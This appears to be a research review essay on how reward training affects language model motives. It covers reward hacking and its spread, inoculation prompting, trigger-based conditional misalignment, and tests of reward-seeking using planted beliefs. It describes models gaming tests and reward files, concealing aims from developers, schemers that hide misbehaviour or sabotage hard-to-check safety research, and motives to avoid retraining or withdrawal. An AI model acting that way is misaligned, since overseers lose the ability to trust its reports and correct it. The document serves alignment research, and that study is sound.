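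*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, falls between these results. It describes four games with loopholes. Models could earn reward by behaving safely only in test-like situations, overstating their confidence in an answer, copying text that an automatic metric favours, or editing an exposed score. The models often learned to exploit these loopholes. Their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, in which case a developer monitoring only that performance would have noticed nothing. The tricks carried over to other tasks in "structured but limited ways", and other models picked them up by imitating a model that had learned them. In several cases, a trick was more persistent when learned through reward than through imitation.

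### One output, two prompts

Suppose a model answers a programming task with code that exits before the tests can run, and the grader gives it a reward of 1. In one training run, the prompt forbids tampering with the tests. In another, the prompt says that passing them is the only goal and that any trick is allowed. The model produces the same output and receives the same reward in both runs, but it disobeys its instructions only in the first.

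In the earlier example, the corner-cutter was ten times as likely as the conscientious Assistant to give the rewarded answer, and three such answers raised the corner-cutter's weight from 1% to 91%. That is roughly the situation when the prompt forbids the trick. When the prompt allows it, a conscientious Assistant might use the trick almost as readily as the corner-cutter. If the ratio is 1.1 instead of 10, three rewarded answers raise the corner-cutter's weight from 1% to only 1.3%.

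*Inoculation prompting* applies this idea by stating in the training prompt that an unwanted behaviour is allowed, so that the model learns less from it about how to behave elsewhere. The developer removes the statement when the model goes into use. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) demonstrates this with training examples in which an assistant always answers in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on them with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed, because the instruction had already accounted for the Spanish.

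A permissive prompt also reduces how much the weights must change. If a model cheats in 1% of attempts under a neutral prompt, training has to multiply the odds of cheating by about 9,800 to reach 99%. If a permissive prompt raises the starting rate to 50%, training has to multiply the odds by only 99 to reach the same level. Because the change is smaller, less of it can spill over into other situations.

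In Anthropic's experiment, inoculation prompting cut the misalignment that followed cheating by 75% to 90%, and the company now uses it in training Claude. It also worked in Jose and Stastny's runs, where the inoculated models still cheated but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from it. The Decoder reports that prompts strictly warning against cheating led to far more misalignment in Anthropic's experiment. When Yudelson and Ivanov tried a severe warning on a model that already cheated, the model obeyed briefly and then went back to cheating, but showed no wider misalignment.

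The method has other limits. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that simple prompts failed on a set of more realistic cheats, and that the only prompt that worked on them borrowed heavily from the instructions used to create the examples. Researchers writing for Anthropic found that training on the same data more times sometimes weakened the protection.

### Teaching the permission in advance

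A prompt works only if the developer controls the training run. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to teach the permission beforehand. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model adopted this view by every direct measure. It spoke well of reward hacking, held to this view in debates and under hostile prompts, and judged its own cheating more favourably.

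The researchers then trained the model by reward on the flawed programming problems. The documents made the spread worse. On a combined scale where higher means more misaligned, the four runs that started with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without documents or inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Part of this gap existed before any reward, because the documents alone made the model more likely to disrupt a monitor, but the gap remained when the researchers left that test out.

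Their explanation is that the documents were meant to override a link between cheating and bad character, which the model had learned from far more text, and may have strengthened it instead. To test whether documents could influence the spread at all, they wrote another 19,000 linking reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that actions are right or wrong according to their results. Llama had no strong association between the two. A model that was trained on these documents and then learned to cheat gave consequentialist reasons much more often than one that had only read the documents or only learned to cheat.

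The study covers one model and one set of problems, and a larger or better written collection of documents might have more effect. But it shows that a model can express a belief convincingly without that belief controlling how it generalises from later rewards, and a developer could easily confuse the two.

### Bad behaviour behind a cue

A model can also pass the usual tests after a remedy and still misbehave in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisoned fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

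They found similar gaps after several attempts to dilute or repair training on insecure code:

| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Request to answer in a code format |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good conversations | Near zero | 0.41% | Request to answer in a code format |
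| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% | Mention of an educational purpose |

The second row is fairly encouraging because the later training left very little misalignment, even with the cue. The third row qualifies Betley and colleagues' original finding that a legitimate reason prevents the spread.

Inoculation can create cues of its own. In another experiment, the training examples matched facts about Hitler's life, and a model trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler when tested without that instruction, but nearly always did when given it. Some also called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. *Hidden-State Similarity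 Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* offers a partial explanation: a prompt can bring back the behaviour if it puts the model in an internal state similar to the one the inoculation prompt produced, even if the wording differs.

This could mean that inoculation only teaches a model to misbehave when it sees the prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), for example, two small models exploited a loophole almost every time under an inoculation prompt and almost never once it was removed. Other evidence suggests that inoculation does more than this. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and some of the protection remained even with the prompt present.

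Dubiński and colleagues trained by imitation, so their figures may overstate the danger when training by reward. Two features of reward training reduced the problem in their experiments. When GPT-4.1 was trained on answers it had written itself, the original prompt triggered misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when it was trained on another model's answers. In a separate experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Neither change eliminated the misalignment, and a developer who doesn't know which training examples were bad has little chance of guessing the cue that triggers it.

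### Rewarding good traits

If bad behaviour can spread from one task to others, good behaviour might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and had a language model write conversations to test each trait in fields such as medicine, law and engineering. One conversation might call for correcting an unsupported medical claim, another for introducing a risky software update in stages. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer.

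These conversations made up 5% of a training run, and OpenAI's standard tasks for training by reward made up the other 95%. The comparison model started from the same point and was trained with the same amount of computing power, but only on the standard tasks. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered topics such as deception, reward hacking, safety and health. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, while scores on three were significantly worse.

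To test how far the effect spreads, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model in which the 5% consisted only of health conversations. This model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On a test with impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.40 against 0.14. Its lead on a general test of misalignment was small enough that it could be due to chance. In the reverse experiment, a model trained without any health or science conversations improved on health evaluations. They compare the result to OpenAI's earlier finding that training on bad health advice makes a model broadly misaligned.

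The most useful control used the same conversations but changed the grading criteria. The model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations when the grader rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions, but it improved significantly on seven with the trait criteria. The gains therefore depended on what the grader rewarded, not just on exposure to difficult ethical situations.

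### What else could explain the gains

The trait-trained model's refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Refusing more can make a model look safer, but it doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when counting only questions that neither model refused.

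The model might also have become better at recognising tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, which should look less like a test. The model improved on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 on the other 37. Some of the difference could arise because the two groups of evaluations measure different things, but the benefit in real use is probably closer to the smaller figure.

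A third complication is that the model also became more capable. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, its score rose from 23.4% to 30.5%, though it had spent less of its training on standard tasks. Perhaps honesty and care help with programming, or perhaps this run went better than the other by chance. The reported error bars cover only variation between test samples, so they can't settle which explanation is right. Jose and Stastny's scores varied considerably between runs with identical settings. Repeating the OpenAI runs would show how much of each gain is due to chance. The health-only experiment also lacks the kind of control that made the main one persuasive, which here would be a run with the same health conversations but a general reward for helpfulness.

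The researchers next tested how well the good behaviour held up when a prompt told the model to act as a bad medical adviser. The comparison model's average score on health evaluations fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. Both responded about equally well to a prompt that encouraged good advice, so the trait training hadn't made the model ignore prompts in general.

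They also retrained models to give bad medical advice. The scores fell by these amounts:

| Evaluation | Model with no training by reward | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less than in the other model. The cause of this resistance is unclear, because the other model had no reward training. The study lacked a comparison model with the same amount of standard reward training but no trait conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long run of any reward training might entrench a model's existing behaviour.

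### Broad habits or goals

In both the harmful and the beneficial experiments, whether training makes the model behave better or worse on other tasks seems to depend on what a rewarded answer implies about the assistant giving it. This implication depends partly on the prompt and partly on what the model already associates with such behaviour. A developer can't predict the effect from the reward alone, since a score of 1 for a cheat led to sabotage in Anthropic's model and to very little in Yudelson and Ivanov's.

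It is harder to tell whether a goal has spread. A model that had acquired a general goal of getting reward should look for ways to get it wherever a score is available, but Yudelson and Ivanov's models usually didn't. In one maze task, they could have found and exploited the file that calculated the reward. They did so the few times they looked, but mostly they tried their first idea and stopped. The researchers concluded that training had taught the models a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them. In the discussion of *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, an OpenAI researcher adds that the company has seen models take misaligned actions in training without adopting anything like a villainous character.

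The Anthropic model looks more like a system with a goal, because it concealed its stated aim and considered the risk of getting caught. But it could also have been writing what a deceptive AI in a story would write, then playing that character on each task separately. Testing whether it pursues the same outcome across different tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

Good behaviour is also hard to classify. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared a range of OpenAI's models and found that a model's score on one alignment evaluation only weakly predicts its score on another, with an average correlation of about 0.1. That correlation is higher than chance would produce, so the evaluations have something in common, but it should be much higher if a single disposition governed all of them. The model trained on health conversations cheated less on impossible coding tasks, but it scored 0.40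 out of 1, which is still far from reliably honest.

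## Does training by reward make a model want reward?

A model that cheats on a test may have learned a trick that works on tests of that kind, or it may be looking for whatever its grader will accept. *Reward-seeking* means choosing actions according to what the model believes its grader rewards. Yudelson and Ivanov's models mostly relied on such tricks. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, points to several leading models that reasoned during training about what their graders would reward, without special prompting. Researchers disagree about how readily training by reward produces such models, and about whether a model that thinks about reward also values it.

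### Reward as a cause of behaviour

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that a trained system does not, in general, optimise reward. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward signal, and from this many people had concluded that a sufficiently clever system would care about the signal. Turner objected that the signal only strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action, and those computations need not represent reward at all.

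Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. When the robot drops a can into the bin, its network is processing the can, the bin and the position of its arm, so the press strengthens those computations. The robot may later work out that the button changes its network, but it still has no reason to press the button itself, because its training has made it pursue binned rubbish rather than button presses. It even has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would strengthen the habit of pressing, and a robot with that habit would bin less rubbish.

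Turner called a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. The robot would fit this definition only if it reliably chose a button press and an empty bin over a full bin and no press. The argument covers policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, but if a system is already thinking about reward when it acts, the update can strengthen those thoughts too. In 2022 Turner expected this to be rare, since a network would have no concept of reward at the start of training.

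### Convergence and imperfect rewards

One objection comes from theorems showing that certain learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of estimated values, one for each situation, and repeatedly recalculates each from the reward available there and the estimates for the situations that can follow. If one remote situation carries an enormous reward, the estimates rise first for situations that lead directly to it, then for those one step further back, until the best policy leads there from every situation.

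Turner replied that if such theorems applied to people, learning would make us cross the world for a sufficiently pleasurable drug. The theorems assume that the algorithm tries every action in every situation, but a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

A newer result fits policy gradients better. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of fixed policies and lets training change only how much weight each one has. Under exact gradient ascent, any policy that earns less than the best one eventually loses all its weight. If two tie for the highest reward, the one that started ahead keeps gaining, as in the three-answer example. So if seeking reward earns even slightly more than doing the task as intended, it eventually replaces the intended behavior, provided it had some weight to begin with.

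Training can take a long time to turn a model towards cheating, even when cheating earns more reward. The research group Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* simulates a model whose honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and whose cheating succeeds on all of them. When the simulation uses the exact gradient, a model that starts out rarely cheating first learns to work honestly, and turns to cheating only with further training. When the simulation uses small samples of attempts, as real training does, a few early samples can send the model straight to cheating from the same starting point.

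In the discussion of Turner's essay, critics made a simpler argument. Whenever the reward doesn't match the task in training, a system that does what it expects to earn reward will outscore one that tries to complete the task. Training would therefore need a nearly perfect reward to produce a system that cares only about the task. For language models, this objection is harder to dismiss than the convergence theorems, because a capable model can often find the mismatch by working out what the grader will accept, without having to try every action.

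### Systems that plan

Another objection concerns systems that search before they act. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, has a network that estimates how promising a position is and a search that looks ahead through possible moves. One critic argued that the network is only a shortcut, because with enough search the program would follow every line to the end of the game and act on the true result. When they are ahead, programs of this kind also give up pieces or territory if that makes a narrow win safer, because the reward depends only on whether they win. A program that had merely learned to value captured pieces would not do this.

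Turner answered that in practice the search relies on the network's estimates, which come from past training and may track something that usually accompanied winning. Turner accepts that a system would be optimising reward if most of its decisions came from searching directly over the reward. The clearest case is AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise reward. The dispute is therefore partly about how much a system's search contributes compared with its trained network. The dispute hardly matters in chess, since a program whose goal is winning and a program whose goal is the reward for winning would make the same moves. But a language model working in software can sometimes reach the files that determine its score, and there a model whose goal is the task could act differently from one whose goal is the reward.

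### What reward hacking shows

By 2025 language models were hacking their rewards so often that people asked Turner whether reward was the target after all. Turner replied that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. One is finding an unintended solution that scores well, such as code written only to pass the tests. The other is trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the function that calculates it. A model can do the first simply because similar shortcuts worked before.

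A model can even tamper out of habit. The small Qwen model learned to overwrite its tests after doing so had earned it reward, so it didn't need to value reward to repeat the trick. Turner also cites an Anthropic experiment that led Claude through a series of steps towards editing its own reward function. Claude made the edit in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. We would expect this if Turner is right, though a model that wanted reward might also hold back if it thought someone would notice.

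A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it wants reward either. If it writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what AI systems say in its training text. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022. A language model has read about reward before reward training begins, so training can strengthen a concept the model already has. The model has also read many stories and essays about AI systems that want reward, and could imitate them. Developers could probably also make a model prioritise reward just by telling it to.

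Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't turn a model into a reward optimiser on its own. To disprove this, a model would have to choose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks and without instructions or examples that taught it to. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. A model that considered its grader before every answer and wrote whatever would score well would not meet this standard. So reward-seeking in the broader sense could become common even if Turner's prediction holds.

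### Motives that fit the same training

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, two AI safety researchers, proposed the *behavioural selection model* in December 2025. They consider the motives a system might have and which of them would lead to behaviour that training reinforces. They define a motive as a pattern in the network that makes the system favour actions it expects to bring about some outcome. They offer the model as a way to predict behaviour, and don't claim that a network contains separate parts for motives and beliefs.

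Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. The agent's code and explanations determine both numbers, and so the reward. The reward determines which motives training strengthens, and so which ones influence the agent after its developer deploys it. That influence then affects how much money or power the agent gains, or whatever else it could bring about.

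To see what this does to the intended motive, suppose that 5 of 100 tests contain mistakes, and that the reward model gives up to 10 points and likes confidence. An agent that wants to write working code passes 95 tests and gets perhaps 7 points for an explanation that admits some doubts, for a total of 102. Agents with three other kinds of motive could all earn the full 110:

- **Reward or something close to it.** The agent works out what the tests and the reward model will accept, and supplies it. Mallen and Shlegeris call such agents *fitness-seekers*, because they aim at whatever makes training keep them.
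- **A later outcome that good scores make possible.** This is Carlsmith's schemer. It scores well so that training leaves its goal alone and the developer puts it to use.
- **A patchwork of narrower drives.** One drive makes the agent satisfy every test, including the wrong ones, and another makes it write confidently. Neither involves the reward or the future.

The motive that training produces depends on how likely the base model makes each possible motive and how easy each is for a network to learn. Ease of learning depends partly on how simple the motive is and how many versions of it exist.

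A patchwork of drives has trouble with unfamiliar tasks. If no existing drive fits but the agent knows what would score well, training will strengthen the more general motive that uses this knowledge. But developers may use only a few kinds of grader, and then one drive for each would be enough. A habit tied to a particular context can also work faster than reasoning about reward each time. Anthropic's model that cheated on programming tasks but behaved well in chat may have had such context-specific drives.

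A schemer has to reason that high scores serve its later goal, but in training this leads to the same action as simply wanting high scores. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Mallen works, suggests that the extra reasoning might fade from lack of use, turning the schemer into a fitness-seeker. A schemer can also give itself away by wrongly concluding that nobody is watching.

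Developers' own tests, by contrast, work against reward-seekers. Between training runs, developers look for bad behaviour and change the training when they find it. An agent that cares only about its present reward has no reason to hide bad behaviour from a later test, while a schemer does. If developers remove every reward-seeker they notice, they could therefore be left with schemers, or with reward-seekers that no longer believe what developers tell them.

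The intended motive can survive training even if it earns less reward. Many current models finish training without ever trying hacks that would have been rewarded, so their behaviour stays closer to the base model's than the selection model predicts for training taken to its limit. Developers can also close the gap in reward. If they repaired the five wrong tests and stopped rewarding false confidence, the agent that wants working code would also earn 110. Inoculation prompting does something similar by making the hack part of what the developer asked for.

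### Reward in the current attempt and beyond it

A model could want reward now or over a much longer time. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period over which training directly pushes the model to do well. A model that wants reward over all time may give up some in the current episode to get more later, while one that wants reward only within the episode has no reason to. If a model with the longer-term goal scores well in training in order to gain power afterwards, Carlsmith counts it as a schemer, even though it wants reward.

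An episode can be shorter or longer than a conversation. Some developers train a model to report, in a separate exchange with its own reward, whether it cheated on the previous task. Suppose an honest confession earns 1, and concealing a trick earns nothing but keeps the developer from fixing it. If the trick adds 0.1 to the reward on each of the next 50 tasks, concealing it earns 5 in total. A model will therefore confess if it wants reward in the current episode, but not if it also counts reward from later ones.

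Training that includes confessions would thus favour the first model over the second, unless the second gives up a point now to protect its goal. If each attempt is isolated from the others, training favours neither. The broader motive might develop first, because texts about AI usually refer to all copies of a system by one name, and a model may learn to treat their rewards as its own. Anders Woodruff, who worked on this question with Mallen, tentatively put the chance that a near-future reward-seeker would care only about the current episode at 55%. He divided the other 45% between models that look beyond the episode and would protect this goal during training (25%) and those that look beyond it but wouldn't (20%). These are personal estimates, and no experiment supports the exact figures.

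Redwood Research describes two further kinds of fitness-seeker. One wants the most reinforcement for its current action, which in simple policy-gradient methods depends on the return,

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …,

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1.2 five steps away adds only 0.71 to the return. This agent would prefer a reward of 1 now, while an agent that wanted the largest total for the episode would wait. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, the two agents act identically.

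The other kind wants to stay in use, whatever its reward. It will pass up a tempting reward if taking the reward might lead developers to retrain or withdraw it. This makes it much harder to spot, and in that respect it resembles a schemer.

### What selection leaves out

Mallen later wrote that the original account should have made clearer how much it omitted. The most important omission was reflection, which might be the main source of an AI system's motives. A capable model can think about what it wants and come to want something else. For example, a model that cares about reward in the current episode might decide that the boundary between episodes is arbitrary and start to care about later ones. Someone who looked only at how the model's actions led to reward would not predict that change.

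The order in which a model meets rewards and penalties can also affect its motives. Suppose graders catch a model using a certain trick early in training and penalise it a few times. The model may never try the trick again, even if a subtler version would later earn more reward. Two models trained on the same tasks by the same graders could therefore end up with different motives.

Models' motives may also change while they are in use, as they share notes, memories and conversations. Mallen compares this to human culture, which explains many human desires that natural selection doesn't. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that an ambitious goal might need to arise in only one copy of a model, which could then pass it on to others through shared memory. If the goal arose in one run in a million, it would appear about ten times in ten million runs, but a test of the model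 on the day of its release would probably miss it.

### When reasoning about reward takes over

The selection account compares motives by what they earn, but doesn't show how quickly one replaces another. *Physics of RL* tries to fill this gap with a simple mathematical model. On any attempt, the language model either reasons about reward, with probability p, or uses skills specific to the task. Reasoning about reward earns s_R on average, and the task-specific way earns s_L. The average reward is

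J = p·s_R + (1 − p)·s_L.

As in the earlier example with logits, p depends on a score z that can take any value: p = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). When z rises slightly, p changes at the rate p(1 − p), and when p rises, J changes at the rate s_R − s_L. Gradient ascent with learning rate α therefore gives

dz/dt = α·p(1 − p)·(s_R − s_L).

The mixture in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* gives the same equation when it has two components, with α = 2.

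If reasoning about reward earns more, z rises, but only slowly when p is small, because the model rarely samples that kind of reasoning and so rarely gets to reinforce it. Converting back to probability makes this worse. A given rise in z adds little to a small p, so the speed of p itself is

dp/dt = α·p²(1 − p)²·(s_R − s_L).

With a constant gap in reward, going from 0.1% to 0.2% takes almost ten times as long as going from 1% to 2%.

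The gap in reward between the two ways may also shrink during training. At first, nearly all attempts use the task-specific way, so nearly all the practice improves its average reward, s_L. Suppose that reasoning about reward always earns 1, and that s_L starts at 0.3 and follows the same kind of S-shaped curve as p, the share of attempts that reason about reward, with the same learning rate. If p starts at 1%, it reaches only about 1.1% by the time s_L reaches 0.99. Reasoning about reward earns more throughout, but the task-specific way becomes nearly as good before reasoning about reward can spread.

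Many varied tasks can change the outcome. What the model learns about grading on one task may carry over to the rest, while a trick for sorting numbers doesn't help with a medical question. Suppose there are N tasks with the same starting values, and each push towards reasoning about reward on one of them gives half as much push on every other. The push on each task is then 1 + (N − 1)/2 times as strong. If task skills don't transfer at all, p has reached these values when s_L gets to 0.99:

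| Tasks trained together | Chance of reasoning about reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 25 | 34% |
| 30 | Over 99.9% |

The change is abrupt because the more often the model seeks reward, the faster p grows and the less practice the task-specific way gets. Reward-seeking takes about 26 tasks to pass 50% from a starting chance of 1%, about 260 from 0.1%, and about 2,600 from 0.01%. *Physics of RL* finds the same pattern, a nearly straight line when both the starting chance and the number of tasks are plotted on logarithmic scales. A developer therefore can't assume that reward-seeking will stay rare just because it is rare in the starting model.

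In this example, if task skills transferred as well as reward-seeking, both kinds of learning would speed up equally, and p would stay at about 1.1% for any number of tasks. *Physics of RL* also simulated tasks that differed in their starting values and in how closely they resembled one another. Reward-seeking became more common as tasks were added, provided that it earned more reward on average and transferred at least as well as task skill. It can also become dominant without an initial lead if the model gets better at it quickly enough.

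### Assumptions and objections

The simple model makes several assumptions that *Physics of RL* itself calls unrealistic:

- Every attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, with nothing in between.
- Both ways of working can eventually reach a perfect score.
- Getting better at one way doesn't help with the other.
- Transfer from different tasks simply adds up.
- Training covers all the tasks at once. (A curriculum of increasing difficulty reportedly made little qualitative difference.)

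The third assumption is especially doubtful, because a model that reasons about what the grader wants must still write the program, and can use everything it has learned about programming. *Physics of RL* notes that including this would make reward-seeking spread more easily, since it would improve whenever task skill did. But one commenter concluded that if reasoning about reward mostly relies on task skill and takes extra effort, the model may do better by just developing the skill. The equations leave out this extra effort, so they can't show which effect would be larger.

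The same commenter pointed out that good transfer isn't unique to reward-seeking. Arithmetic helps with many tasks too, and so might reading instructions carefully. The mathematics would apply equally to either, since only the labels in the equations refer to reward. The mathematics shows that training on varied tasks favours general ways of working over narrow ones. Whether the most general one is "find out what the grader wants" or "find out what the user wants" depends on which scores higher, and so on how well the graders measure what users want.

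Other comments questioned what the model counts as reward-seeking. Someone might train an agent to improve a user's health with a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent could take over its own reward signal, force the user to exercise endlessly, or give sensible advice. Any of these could result from careful planning, so the division between reward-seeking and task skill doesn't match the division between bad and good outcomes. The reply was that the model concerns only whether the agent thinks about the grading process, and that an agent that does so may still behave well.

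*Physics of RL* proposes an experiment to test the central claim. Researchers would build tasks on which reasoning about reward gives a known advantage, and train a model on examples until it reasons that way at a chosen rate. They would then train copies of the model by reward on different numbers of tasks. If the claim is right, reward-seeking should take over from a lower starting rate in copies trained on more tasks. Training on each task alone would show whether the advantage and the speed of learning have the predicted effects.

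### After training ends

The motives that fit training equally well lead to different behaviour once the situation changes. These are the expected reactions of idealised models, each with a single kind of motive:

| What the model wants | It learns that the grader now rewards something else | Developers honestly offer it maximum reward for misbehaving | It gets reward for reporting a copy of itself that cheats |
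|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in the current episode | Changes its behaviour at once | Accepts | Reports it |
| To stay in use | Changes, if that helps it stay in use | Declines | May keep quiet |
| A later outcome, through scheming | Changes while it needs high scores | Declines | May keep quiet |
| A patchwork of drives | Mostly continues as before | Depends on the drives | Depends on the drives |
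| The intended goal | Keeps doing the task as intended | Declines | Reports it |

Redwood Research calls the offer in the third column an honest test. Developers give a model real control over its reward inside an isolated system and tell it the truth about the arrangement, including that they may not release a model that misbehaves. A model that cares only about the current episode loses nothing by accepting, so acceptance would be informative. Refusal is less informative because it is consistent with four of the five rows, and a reward-seeker might also refuse if it didn't believe the offer. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model whose choices could be interpreted in almost any way, because it reasoned at such length about what its testers wanted it to think.

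Changing the grader is a more direct way to test whether a model seeks reward or has a patchwork of habits and goals. A reward-seeker would adapt once it learned what the new grader rewards, perhaps from one sentence in the prompt, while a model with fixed habits would need retraining. Turner's argument suggests that models will have many such habits, along with goals such as binning rubbish. If the simple model is right, quick adaptation should become more common as developers train on more varied tasks.

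A reward-seeker's behaviour is harder to predict when no grader is present. It might act as though it were still in training, since it often can't be sure that it isn't. It would then work well wherever it thought someone might check, and Redwood Research expects the damage to appear in work that people can't easily check. If asked for AI safety research, for example, it could write a report that looks thorough but contains errors its readers won't find. A schemer could hand in the same report, hoping to be trusted with more important work later, but the reward-seeker would write a better one if the developer found a better way to grade it.

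## How can developers test which goal was learned?

When a developer and a grader want the same thing, a model that follows one behaves like a model that follows the other. A useful test has to make the two goals lead to different behavior, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Researchers can do this with a language model by changing what it believes its grader wants.

### Planting opposite beliefs

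Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published a test of this kind in July 2026, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They made two copies of a model, used synthetic document finetuning to give the copies opposite beliefs about the grader, and compared what the copies did.

Most of the beliefs concern Python style. A programmer can build a list with one compact expression, called a list comprehension, or with a loop several lines long, and neither is better. The other two choices are between single and double quotation marks, and between code that catches errors and code that stops when one occurs.

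Changing one belief isn't enough. A model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions might use them to please the grader, or it might assume that users like them too. In early trials, the researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that a fictional EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions. The researchers therefore always set two parties against each other. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other copy learns the reverse. In other versions, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional EU law takes the place of users. The measure is

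gap = R(grader prefers f, other party prefers the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, other party prefers f),

where R is the share of outputs with feature f, such as comprehensions. Suppose a model writes comprehensions 70% of the time out of habit. If neither belief affects it, both copies stay at 70% and the gap is zero. If the copies write comprehensions 95% and 10% of the time, the gap is 85 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means that the model sides with the other party.

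According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, each copy learns from about 9,200 invented documents, half about each party. The documents describe what the parties prefer or reward, but they never show a model acting on this information, because the copies could imitate that model.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would be much easier. The researchers tried this too, and found that a capable model may treat the stated conflict as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 did so and wrote the code that users were said to prefer. The size of the gap also depended on which part of the prompt contained the conflict. On checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 (copies saved at different points in training), the researchers found growth in reward-seeking when they used planted beliefs but not when they used prompts. They take this as a reason to distrust the prompts. That argument is partly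 circular because nobody knew beforehand how much the checkpoints sought reward. The method therefore also needs checking on models whose preferences are known.

### Checks on models with known preferences

The researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified which party each version was trained to please every time. For example, when the test set the grader against users, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour.

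On three other coding tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original model had already favoured the grader, and this version had learned its new preference least well. It had still moved towards users compared with the original, so the test is better at detecting a change in a model than at establishing which party the model favours overall.

Redwood Research supplied two models for a more independent check. It had trained both by reward on coding tasks, and both had learned to cheat by changing the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. In a version of Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had separately formed the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply.

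The invented documents didn't mention the cheats, so a habit of changing test files can't explain why these models also changed their coding style. This suggests a broader tendency than Yudelson and Ivanov saw when they trained the same two models to cheat and found mostly a set of tricks. But following a known preference about loops takes no effort, so a model could readily do that and still seldom do the work of finding out how an unfamiliar task is scored.

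### What changed during o3's training

The researchers then tested four checkpoints from a training run for o3 that rewarded capability and included no safety training. They made 36 finetuned versions of each checkpoint to cover every combination of parties and coding styles, and ran them on 14 coding tests. The average gap in the grader's favour across the tests grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed much less.

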